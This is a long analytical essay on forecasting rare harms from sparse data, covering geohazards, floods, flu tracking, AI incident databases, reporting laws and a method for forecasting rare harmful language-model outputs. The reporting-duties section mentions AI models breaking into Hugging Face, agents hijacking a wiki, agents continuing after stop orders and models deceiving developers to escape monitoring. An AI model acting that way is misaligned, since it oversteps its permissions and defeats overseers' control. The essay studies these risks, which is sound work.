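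Elmo and colleagues conclude that engineers must train and validate an algorithm separately for each project, and that an algorithm trained for one project would not transfer to another. Pu's work is some evidence against so strict a rule, because the predictions for a diamond mine in northern Canada matched the rockbursts observed there, but one mine is not enough to estimate an error rate. Elmo and colleagues' objection is strongest where each project has few cases and the inputs leave out things that differ between projects. Kayembe and Ferentinou's six inputs leave out the blasting, the speed of digging and the roof supports, so two tunnels with identical inputs can have very different risks.

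### Fuzzy rules and the Matera landslide map

Some engineers prefer fuzzy logic because they can read its rules. In ordinary logic a slope is either steep or not, but fuzzy logic uses a curve called a membership function to give it a value for "steep" between 0 and 1. If that curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 20 degrees to 1 at 40 degrees, a 35-degree slope has a value of 0.75 for "steep" and, if "gentle" is defined as the opposite, 0.25 for "gentle".

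An engineer might write two rules: if a slope is steep and heavily fractured, its susceptibility to landslides is 0.9; if it is gentle, its susceptibility is 0.1. Say that the rock on this slope counts as heavily fractured to degree 0.6. One common way to handle "and" is to take the smaller degree, so the steep rule applies with strength 0.6 and the gentle rule with strength 0.25. The system's answer is the average of the two susceptibilities, weighted by those strengths:

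(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.25) = 0.66.

A neuro-fuzzy system keeps rules of this form but uses neural-network training to adjust the curves and the outputs until they fit recorded cases. Sdao, Lioi and colleagues (2013), in *Landslide susceptibility assessment by using a neuro-fuzzy model*, built one for Matera in southern Italy, where landslides threaten medieval churches cut into the side of a ravine. They mapped 113 landslides from aerial photographs and field surveys, and divided the area into about 41,000 squares, each three metres across. They recorded nine factors for each square, including the type of rock, the slope, the density of fractures and the geometric conditions for blocks to slide or topple. They combined factors into three indices and used these as inputs to the final model.

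Sdao and colleagues picked landslide squares and an equal number of other squares at random, then used half of them to build the map and the other half to test it. On the test half, the model correctly classified 79% of the landslide squares and 95% of the others, an overall accuracy of 87%.

This test is easier than it looks because the squares were chosen at random. The test half contained 1,365 landslide squares, so the 113 landslides must have covered about 2,700 in all, or an average of 24 each. A landslide of that size would almost certainly have squares in both halves, and neighbouring squares have nearly the same slope and rock. The landslide squares in the test half therefore closely resembled those used for training. A stricter test would withhold whole landslides, or one side of the ravine, from training.

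Sdao and colleagues also had to choose a shape for the membership curves. They tried eight and kept the one with the highest AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen landslide square a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one. The AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The geology of Matera gave no reason to prefer the winning shape beforehand, so part of its lead may be luck, and only testing the model on new landslides could show how much.

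The equal mix of squares also makes the map's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. Landslides covered only about 7% of the real area. If the model flags 79% of those squares and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only a little over half the flagged squares have a landslide on them, compared with 94% in the test. Some of the other flagged squares may fail later, and the map is meant to find them. But it doesn't show when they might fail, because Sdao and colleagues set out to predict where slopes are prone to fail, whatever the interval between failures. A planner can use the map to decide which church to reinforce first, but not to estimate how many landslides to expect in the next ten years.

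### Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

With far more data, a model can be made to work at a new site. Hydrologists normally fit a flood model to each river from a long record of its flow, but only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a flow gauge. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, instead used Google's resources to train a single model for all rivers on about 152,000 years of combined records from 5,680 gauges.

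The model is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. For each river, it uses the past 365 days of weather, the weather forecast for the coming week and fixed features of the landscape to predict the flow on each day of that week.

The test was much stricter than those for rockbursts and landslides. Nearing and colleagues divided the gauges into groups and scored each group with a model trained without those gauges or the years being scored. They compared the model with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood-warning system. Refitting GloFAS for every split would have taken too much computing, so some of its scores come from rivers and years to which its developers had already fitted it, which gives it an advantage.

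The researchers looked at floods of different return periods. A ten-year flood is one that a river reaches once in ten years on average. They scored each system by combining its precision, the share of predicted floods that happened, with its recall, the share of actual floods that it predicted. The combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and reaches 1 only if there are no misses and no false alarms.

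For two-year floods, Google's model scored higher than GloFAS at 70% of the gauges. For floods up to the five-year size, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. For ten-year floods, it scored higher than GloFAS at 49% of the gauges, the same at about 27%, and lower at about 24%.

This is strong evidence that a statistical predictor can work at sites it has never met, contrary to what Elmo and colleagues expect in rock engineering. The model could draw on data from thousands of other rivers, all governed by the same physics. But beating the existing system is a modest standard. The model's average F1 score for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in its worst region, South America, to 0.46 in its best, the southwest Pacific.

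Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, argue that even those scores are too generous. Nearing and colleagues counted a flood as correctly predicted if the real and modelled rivers each crossed their own threshold within two days of each other. Suppose a model always underestimates flow by 20%, and the real ten-year threshold is 1,000 cubic metres a second. The modelled threshold is then 800. If the real river peaks at 1,050 and the modelled one at 840, the forecast counts as a success, although 840 would not be a ten-year flood on the real river.

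Li and colleagues rescored the same-day estimates, requiring the modelled flow to cross the real threshold on the right day. The model then caught fewer than 6% of ten-year floods, and only 7% of its alarms for ten-year floods and 1% for 100-year floods were correct. Timing accounts for much of the drop. When they kept the separate thresholds and added only the right-day requirement, the typical F1 for five-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

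Both ways of scoring are useful. On a river with no gauge, nobody knows the real threshold, so a warning service has to judge whether the modelled flow is unusual for the model. The original scoring measures how well that works. A dam operator who needs to know whether the water will pass a certain height needs the stricter scoring. The same-day rule is harsh, since a flood predicted for Tuesday that comes on Wednesday counts as both a false alarm and a miss. But a two-day allowance is hard to defend for an estimate of today's flow. GloFAS's scores also fell under the stricter scoring, so Google's claim to have improved on GloFAS is better supported than its claim of reliability for extreme floods.

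Google has since replaced the model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), Google's own evaluation, tested the new version on 1,223 river basins. Its forecasts were as accurate as the old model's same-day estimates up to six days ahead on rivers with a gauge, and one day ahead on rivers without one. The accuracy measure, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, compares a model's squared errors over the whole flow record with those from always predicting the river's average flow. It covers ordinary days as well as floods, so the result does not answer Li and colleagues' criticism. The result does show that local flow records still help considerably, even when a model is trained on data from around the world.

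Forecasters can partly predict where such a model will perform poorly. Nearing and colleagues trained a separate model to predict from a basin's geography whether the flood model would score above or below its own average there, and the predictions were right about 73% of the time. Dry basins and large ones tended to be harder to forecast. They could not reliably predict from geography whether Google's model or GloFAS would do better at a given place.

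### Needless complexity in aftershock forecasts

A complex model can do well on a fair test even if its complexity adds little. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around past large earthquakes into blocks five kilometres across, calculated how the main shock had changed the stress in each block, and recorded which blocks had aftershocks. Their network had six hidden layers and 13,451 adjustable parameters. It reached an AUC of 0.85 on earthquakes withheld from training, compared with 0.58 for the measure of stress change seismologists had traditionally used.

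Mignan and Broccardo (2019) replied in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* that a logistic regression with two parameters did as well as the deep neural network with 13,451. Logistic regression is equivalent to a single neuron in such a network. They also matched the network's performance using the distance from the ruptured fault and the average slip along it. Seismologists have long known that aftershocks cluster near large ruptures, and the network added little to that knowledge.

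The original study was still useful. DeVries and colleagues had compared their network's predictions with simple measures of stress and found that several of these accounted for nearly all of the pattern. The network therefore helped to show that the traditional measure was a poor one. But its high score didn't show that deep learning was needed, because the only serious alternative in the test was weak. A forecaster who adds a model with two or three parameters to every comparison will catch this mistake with little effort. She can also work out by hand how that model will behave at a new site.

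### Drift in Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. It began in 2008 and was appealing because it was faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrived about two weeks late. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) examined its record in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

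Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 points of official flu data and kept the best matches. With so many candidates, some match by chance. Searches for high-school basketball matched because its season, like flu's, is in winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. This suggests that it was partly detecting winter. Google revised it, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In February 2013 its figure was more than double the CDC's.

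Lazer and colleagues attributed part of the error to changes in the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could lead healthy or mildly ill people to search more about flu. The same number of cases then produced more searches. Testing on withheld data from before these changes could not have revealed the problem, because searches and illness were related differently then.

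Simply projecting the CDC's own figures forward from two or three weeks earlier gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two methods reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data did contain useful information. The engineers could have used it by regularly correcting their estimates against new official figures. That correction requires a reliable count of what is being forecast, even if the count arrives late, and forecasters of AI harms often have no such count.

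River flow patterns also change when people build dams or the climate warms, but usually over years. Google Flu Trends became inaccurate faster because it measured human behaviour through a search engine that Google kept changing. Chatbot logs are a flawed measure of misuse for the same reason.

### Storms stronger than any in the record

AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed past weather instead of calculating the air's motion from physical equations, and in ordinary weather they now rival the best conventional forecasts. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can predict "gray swans", events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

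Researchers tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained a version of FourCastNet, a model first developed at Nvidia, on data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. When they used it to forecast Category 5 storms, it consistently underestimated their strength, while a version trained on the full record did better. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because people who expect a moderate storm may stay in their homes.

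In another version, the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. This model could still forecast strong storms there with some skill because it had learned from those in other oceans. The result fits the flood forecasts well. A model can apply a pattern from one place to another if its data include events of that strength somewhere, but it has trouble with events of a strength not found anywhere in its data.

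Deleting storms from a data set is an artificial test, and FourCastNet is not the best AI weather model. A later paper, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used real events to compare several leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based forecast was more accurate at nearly all lead times for heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the severity of those they did predict, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

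The equations behind the physics-based forecast hold in a storm of any strength, though the computer only approximates them. Holling expected understanding to bring this benefit, and it explains how one model can be more accurate than another on average but less accurate in the cases that matter most. Record-breaking days are so rare that they hardly affect an average score. A developer who wants to know how well a model predicts them has to score them separately, as Li and colleagues did for floods, and will often find few to score. Only about 260 of the 5,065 river basins they examined had a 100-year flood in the record.

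### When a few events carry the losses

A heavy tail makes total damage hard to predict even from a record with no errors, no drift and no missing cases.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for such tails. If the smallest possible loss is m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a. The smaller the exponent a, the heavier the tail and the more often very large losses occur. If a is greater than 1, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1). With m at $1,000 and a at 1.2, the average is $6,000.

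To find how much of the total comes from the worst events, let q be the fraction that counts as worst. The loss that marks the start of this group satisfies (m/x)^a = q, so x = m × q^(−1/a). Adding up the expected losses above that point and dividing by the overall average gives the group's share:

share = q^(1 − 1/a).

For a = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, so the worst 10% of events account for 68% of the expected loss, the worst 1% for 46%, and the worst 0.1% for 32%. With the figures above, the worst 0.1% are events that cost more than about $316,000.

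An analyst with a complete and accurate record of 100 events has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of having no example of the worst 0.1% of events, which carry nearly a third of the expected loss. Records without such an event show an average loss of about $4,100, compared with the true $6,000, and more than half of them show an average below $4,100. In the other 10% of cases, the record includes an enormous loss that makes the average far too high, since a single event of $1 million adds $10,000 to an average over 100.

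When losses are heavy-tailed, more data improve an estimate of the average only slowly. For ordinary measurements such as people's heights, four times as many cases halve the typical error in the average. For Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.2, the typical error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of events, so halving it takes 64 times as many. An analyst with 100 events would need 6,400, and the process producing them would have to stay the same while they were collected.

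She could instead estimate the exponent from all 100 events and calculate the average from it, which uses the moderate losses to infer the extreme ones. This is better than taking the plain average if the Pareto pattern continues beyond the largest loss on record, but she can't check that from the record. The estimate is also imprecise. If the true exponent is 1.2, 95% of estimates from 100 events would fall between about 0.96 and 1.44. An exponent of 1.44 gives an average loss of about $3,300, while an exponent of 1 or below gives no finite average.

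Real losses always have a ceiling, and knowing it helps. If no loss could exceed $10 million, the average in the example would fall from $6,000 to a little over $5,000, and losses in the worst possible year would be limited. For physical hazards, engineers can sometimes calculate a ceiling from the energy a body of rock can store or the water a valley can hold. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a cyberattack that spreads through shared software, and the only certain ceiling is the value of everything connected to that software.

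## What records of AI incidents can predict

Most public records of AI harm include only harms that someone has written about. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that searches reputable news media for AI-related harm.

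*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. A driverless car that narrowly misses a cyclist could therefore count as an incident in the database but not under the OECD's definition. There is also no agreed way to count repeated failures. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people, an editor could record one incident or 10,000.

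### Why a count of reports is not a risk

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms reported.

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in one year and 40 million times in the next, and reports of harm rise from 100 to 200. Although the number of reports has doubled, the rate has halved, from 10 reports per million uses to 5.

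If people reported the same share of harms in both years, the harm per use also halved. But if they reported half of all harms in the first year and, as the novelty wore off, only an eighth in the second, then harms rose from 200 to 1,600, and the rate doubled from 20 to 40 per million uses. The 200 reports in the second year are therefore consistent with harm per use having either halved or doubled.

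### Corrections borrowed from public health

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, since they never see every infection and hear about many late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database.

They first corrected for reporting delay. Reports of driverless-car incidents appeared 170 days after the event on average, so counts for the latest months are always too low. From past delays, an analyst can estimate what share of recent incidents has been reported and scale up the count, a method epidemiologists call nowcasting. If half of all incidents are usually reported within a month, four known incidents from last month give an estimate of eight.

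Next they adjusted for exposure, using miles driven for cars and a proxy measure for deepfakes. They also adjusted the deepfake counts for media attention by estimating how much the counts vary with Google searches for "deepfake" and removing that variation. This correction can remove too much, because a real wave of deepfake fraud would also increase those searches.

Abraham and colleagues then sorted the corrected series into six phases, each meant to suggest a different response from regulators.

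| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, which may only mean that nobody has detected any |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that safeguards have not reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm |
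| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent, minor incidents under working controls |

Simple rules assign the phase based on how far incidents are above or below their average and whether they have been rising over three months. Any clear rise counts as rapid expansion, whatever the level. When most months have no incidents, one or two extra news stories can be enough to count as rapid expansion.

### Driverless cars as a test

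California allows an unusually good test of such records because companies that test driverless cars on its public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They count 85 months in that period, but the dates span only 74, so the percentages that follow may be slightly off.

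The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one), so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

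Small numbers explain part of this weak correlation. Suppose California averages nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists report one in twelve at random. The correlation would then be only about 0.45. The two records also cover different events, since the database includes some incidents from outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Still, the actual correlation of 0.123 is well below 0.45, and an analyst who had only the database could not have worked out when collisions rose.

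Abraham and colleagues also assigned phases to each series separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, but some matches would occur by luck. If one series were in rapid expansion 20% of the time and the other 30%, they would coincide there in 6% of months even if they were unrelated. Adding up such figures for all the phases gives an expected agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two series achieved:

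kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The phases could not have matched in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents and California had at least one collision. They matched in only 13 of the other 39 months.

Different records of AI incidents can diverge, as they did for the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but this fall did not appear in the AI Incident Database, where driverless-car incidents were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute that rise to press coverage, though it could easily be chance. The fall in collisions doesn't show that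 Cruise's cars had become safer, since they were off the road.

Mileage makes it possible to calculate an incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to decline, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. The evidence for a decline is weak, because a slope at least that steep would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The rate also combines incidents from several places with miles from California alone. Dividing California's collision reports by its miles would give a better rate.

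Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the incident reports and identified three turning points: the first Waymo incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is a sensible use of the database, since the reports contain far more information than a count of incidents. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, so the exercise does not show that a panel could recognise a turning point as it happened.

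### A forecast that falls below zero

Abraham and colleagues also forecast driverless-car incidents for the twelve months from March 2025. They used ARIMA, a standard family of models that predict a series from its past values and past forecasting errors. In the version that fitted best, each new forecast is the previous forecast plus 4.6% of the latest error. A month with three more incidents than forecast raises the next forecast by only 0.14 incidents.

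The result was a flat line of 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes impossible negative counts because the model treats errors as equally likely in both directions, which poorly describes a series that is zero more than half the time and sometimes jumps to four.

The upper end of the interval is also misleading, so cutting the interval off at zero would not fix it. If incidents occur independently at 0.8 a month, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of this kind, gives a 4.7% chance of three or more in any month. A regulator who took 2.5 as the limit of normal variation would therefore have about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm each year, even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

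The forecast also assumes that the future resembles the average of the past. It cannot account for a company doubling or withdrawing its fleet, and such changes moved the real series most. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the impossible negative values and recommend models designed for counts. Their paper appeared after the forecast period ended, but they do not compare the forecast with what happened.

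### Deepfakes without a mileage figure

Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated exposure from stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star is a public bookmark that a user gives a project. They added up the stars of eight popular tools for swapping faces and cloning voices, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of use.

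After adjusting for stars and media attention, Abraham and colleagues found an upward break in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts. Incidents averaged well under one a month before the break and 6.5 a month afterwards. The adjusted series stayed at a higher level for the remaining 43 months, which they call endemic and unmitigated.

The date of the break is uncertain. The paper links it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its list of tools associates Roop with a surge in use in 2023. Repeating the analysis with other half-lives for the stars moved the break to February 2022, and a rerun with the original 24-month half-life put it in September 2021. The later years differ from the earlier ones in every version, so the record supports a shift around that time but not a particular month or cause.

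Stars are a weak measure of exposure. A student who bookmarks a tool and never opens it adds one star, the same as a fraudster who uses it a thousand times, and someone who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service adds none. This makes the most recent months hard to interpret. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most on record, but the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown too. In one version of the analysis, those eight months count as "rare and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the risk has returned to normal or stars have grown faster than incidents.

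The adjustment is also a problem, because the adjusted series measures how far incidents depart from the statistical model's curve for the general trend over time. A positive value means there were more incidents than the curve predicts, which doesn't necessarily mean that the rate of harm per deepfake is high.

The record leaves the number of incidents in the following year very uncertain. Three forecasting methods gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest forecasts, 0 to 6 and 12 to 21, do not overlap. Abraham and colleagues offer the average, 9.3, as a planning figure, but recommend preparing for several scenarios. Preparing for several scenarios is sounder than planning around the average, because the three methods rest on incompatible assumptions about whether the growth has ended.

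### Sudden bursts of activity

Forecasters face a similar difficulty in cybersecurity, although its records are much richer than those on deepfake fraud. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to forecast how many sightings a particular software flaw would have over time. A sighting may be published attack code, a detection by a scanner or a social media post. Most flaws have no sightings on most days, then a burst when someone publishes a working attack.

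They began with SARIMAX, an extension of ARIMA that can include seasonal patterns and outside variables, here a score for the flaw's severity. It failed partly because such models usually need 50 to 100 observations, and a defender who has just learned of a flaw has perhaps ten days of data. After a spike, the model extended the decline and forecast a negative number of sightings. With so little data, its forecast intervals often spanned many orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms of the counts helped a little, but the severity score added almost nothing because it hardly changes from day to day.

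Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recommend simpler methods. Poisson regression never forecasts a negative count, and they found it more stable on weekly totals than on daily ones. For a flaw past its peak, they suggest exponential decay:

y(t) = a × e^(−bt) + c,

where c is the background level and b sets how fast interest fades. With a at 40, b at 0.2 and c at 1, a flaw has 41 sightings on the first day and about 6 ten days later. For a flaw that is still attracting attention, they use a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Their software chooses between the two by checking whether recent sightings slope up or down.

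This is reasonable for planning the next week's work, but it does not forecast the turning point, because the rule switches to decay only once sightings have begun to fall. When the researchers hid the latest data on one flaw and made a Poisson forecast, it overestimated the sightings that followed. They tested only a few flaws and judged the results mostly from graphs, so there is little evidence that their alternatives are accurate. The evidence against SARIMAX on short records is stronger, because the model can forecast negative counts, which are impossible. They say SARIMAX can work well for the total number of new software flaws, which is a long and fairly smooth series.

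Sightings also measure attention as much as danger, because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count a social-media post the same as a confirmed attack. They plan to separate the two.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Many of these weaknesses come from voluntary reporting, so an obvious remedy is to make reporting compulsory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had done this for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that require reporting.

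| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-car rules | Every collision during testing on public roads, plus yearly miles | 10 days for a collision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code adds 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
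| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First public totals due in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | Not compared here | Takes effect in January 2027 |

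The wording of Article 55 comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the new European dates come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues set out the other triggers and most of the deadlines. California will expand its reporting requirements for driverless cars from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

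So far, reporting duties for frontier models have produced individual cases rather than incident rates. OpenAI disclosed to the EU's AI Office that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). It also filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki. In August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*), some of them about how developers monitor their models after release. California's first figures will be anonymised totals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

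The reporting rules have gaps where information about loss of control would be most useful. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no clear deadline applies when a model behaves in a way nobody intended but does no measurable harm. The European duty to report also begins only when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to a model it had never released. Bastians and Herbosch consider that breach reportable but warn that future ones may not be. In the United States, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the same incident to call for stronger duties to share information. SB 53 does cover one kind of event even if nobody has been injured, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

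### What compulsory reporting could and could not predict

For harms that recur, compulsory reporting could greatly improve forecasts if the law also requires developers to report use, as California's driverless-car rules do. The fields that Sidhu and colleagues discuss in the EU's template cover the product, the dates, the cause and the damage, but not the total amount of use. Suppose developers reported two million hours of operation and 40 cases in which an agent continued after a valid order to stop. The rate would be 20 per million hours, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 27, which is precise enough to compare two agents or notice a serious deterioration.

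Even when the law requires developers to report incidents, they can report only those that someone detects. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Counts from before and after a new reporting duty are not comparable, because reports jump when the law takes effect even if harm does not. Failures that involve several companies' AI agents may also go uncounted. Tech Policy Press's *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the EU's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one failure on one occasion.

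High reporting thresholds keep the number of reports small. If a state received four reports of critical incidents in a year, the true rate could plausibly be from about one to ten a year. If reports fell to two the next year, officials could conclude almost nothing about whether safety had improved.

Incident reports can give at most an upper bound on the rate of events that have never happened. If agents ran for two million hours without a catastrophic loss of control, the rule of three would put that bound at 1.5 per million hours. This is far too high to be reassuring, and it would not apply to models that have not been built yet.

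Records of near misses could help, and Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries collect them systematically while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If developers reported 200 near misses a year and one in 1,000 ordinarily turned into a disaster, analysts could expect a disaster about once every five years. The reports would give them the number of near misses, but they would have to estimate the fraction that become disasters some other way.

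## What tests of AI models and capability trends can predict

Developers can test a model before they release it, whereas incident records grow only after something has gone wrong. They can give the model the same request thousands of times, which provides comparable cases and an exact count of how many times it could have failed. They use such tests to estimate how often a model will produce harmful outputs once millions of people use it. Researchers also track how test results improve from one model to the next to estimate when models will gain abilities that none has yet.

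### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the harm rate but not an estimate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, developed a method for forecasting from such a test.

Their method relies on a language model's ability to answer the same query differently each time. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may comply once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If that probability is 0.001, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a safe answer and miss the small risk that measuring the probability would reveal.

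The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. To forecast that rise, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score, so 0.001 becomes −1.93 and 0.01 becomes −1.53. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the researchers assume that

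ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three shapes for the far end of a distribution, and this line matches one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers give only an informal argument for choosing it. They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

To extend the line, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and since ln(1/n) = −ln n,

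−ln n = aQ + b, so Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

Reversing the score gives −ln p = e^(−Q), and therefore

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it falls by another third, to 3.07, the forecast probability for the worst query in 10,000 is about 0.046. A further fall of a third, to 2.05, gives about 0.13 for the worst in 100,000. Multiplying the probability by ten each time would instead give forecasts of 0.1 and 1.

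The paper's formula for Q has −b where the line before it implies +b. With −b, the figures in the example would put the worst query in 10,000 at 0.99. The paper's results are far too accurate to have come from that formula, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint.

The same line also gives the share of queries whose probability of producing a harmful answer is above any chosen level, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when users ask each query once. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

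### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two released Claude models and the base versions of both. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model.

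They compared their method with a log-normal one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast for extreme queries depends mostly on ordinary ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
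| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities. The average gap between the forecast and the true probability was below 0.02, so a developer would be much more likely to confuse one in a billion with one in a million than to mistake a harmless query for one that usually works.

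The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. It is better to overestimate, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model she would otherwise have held back.

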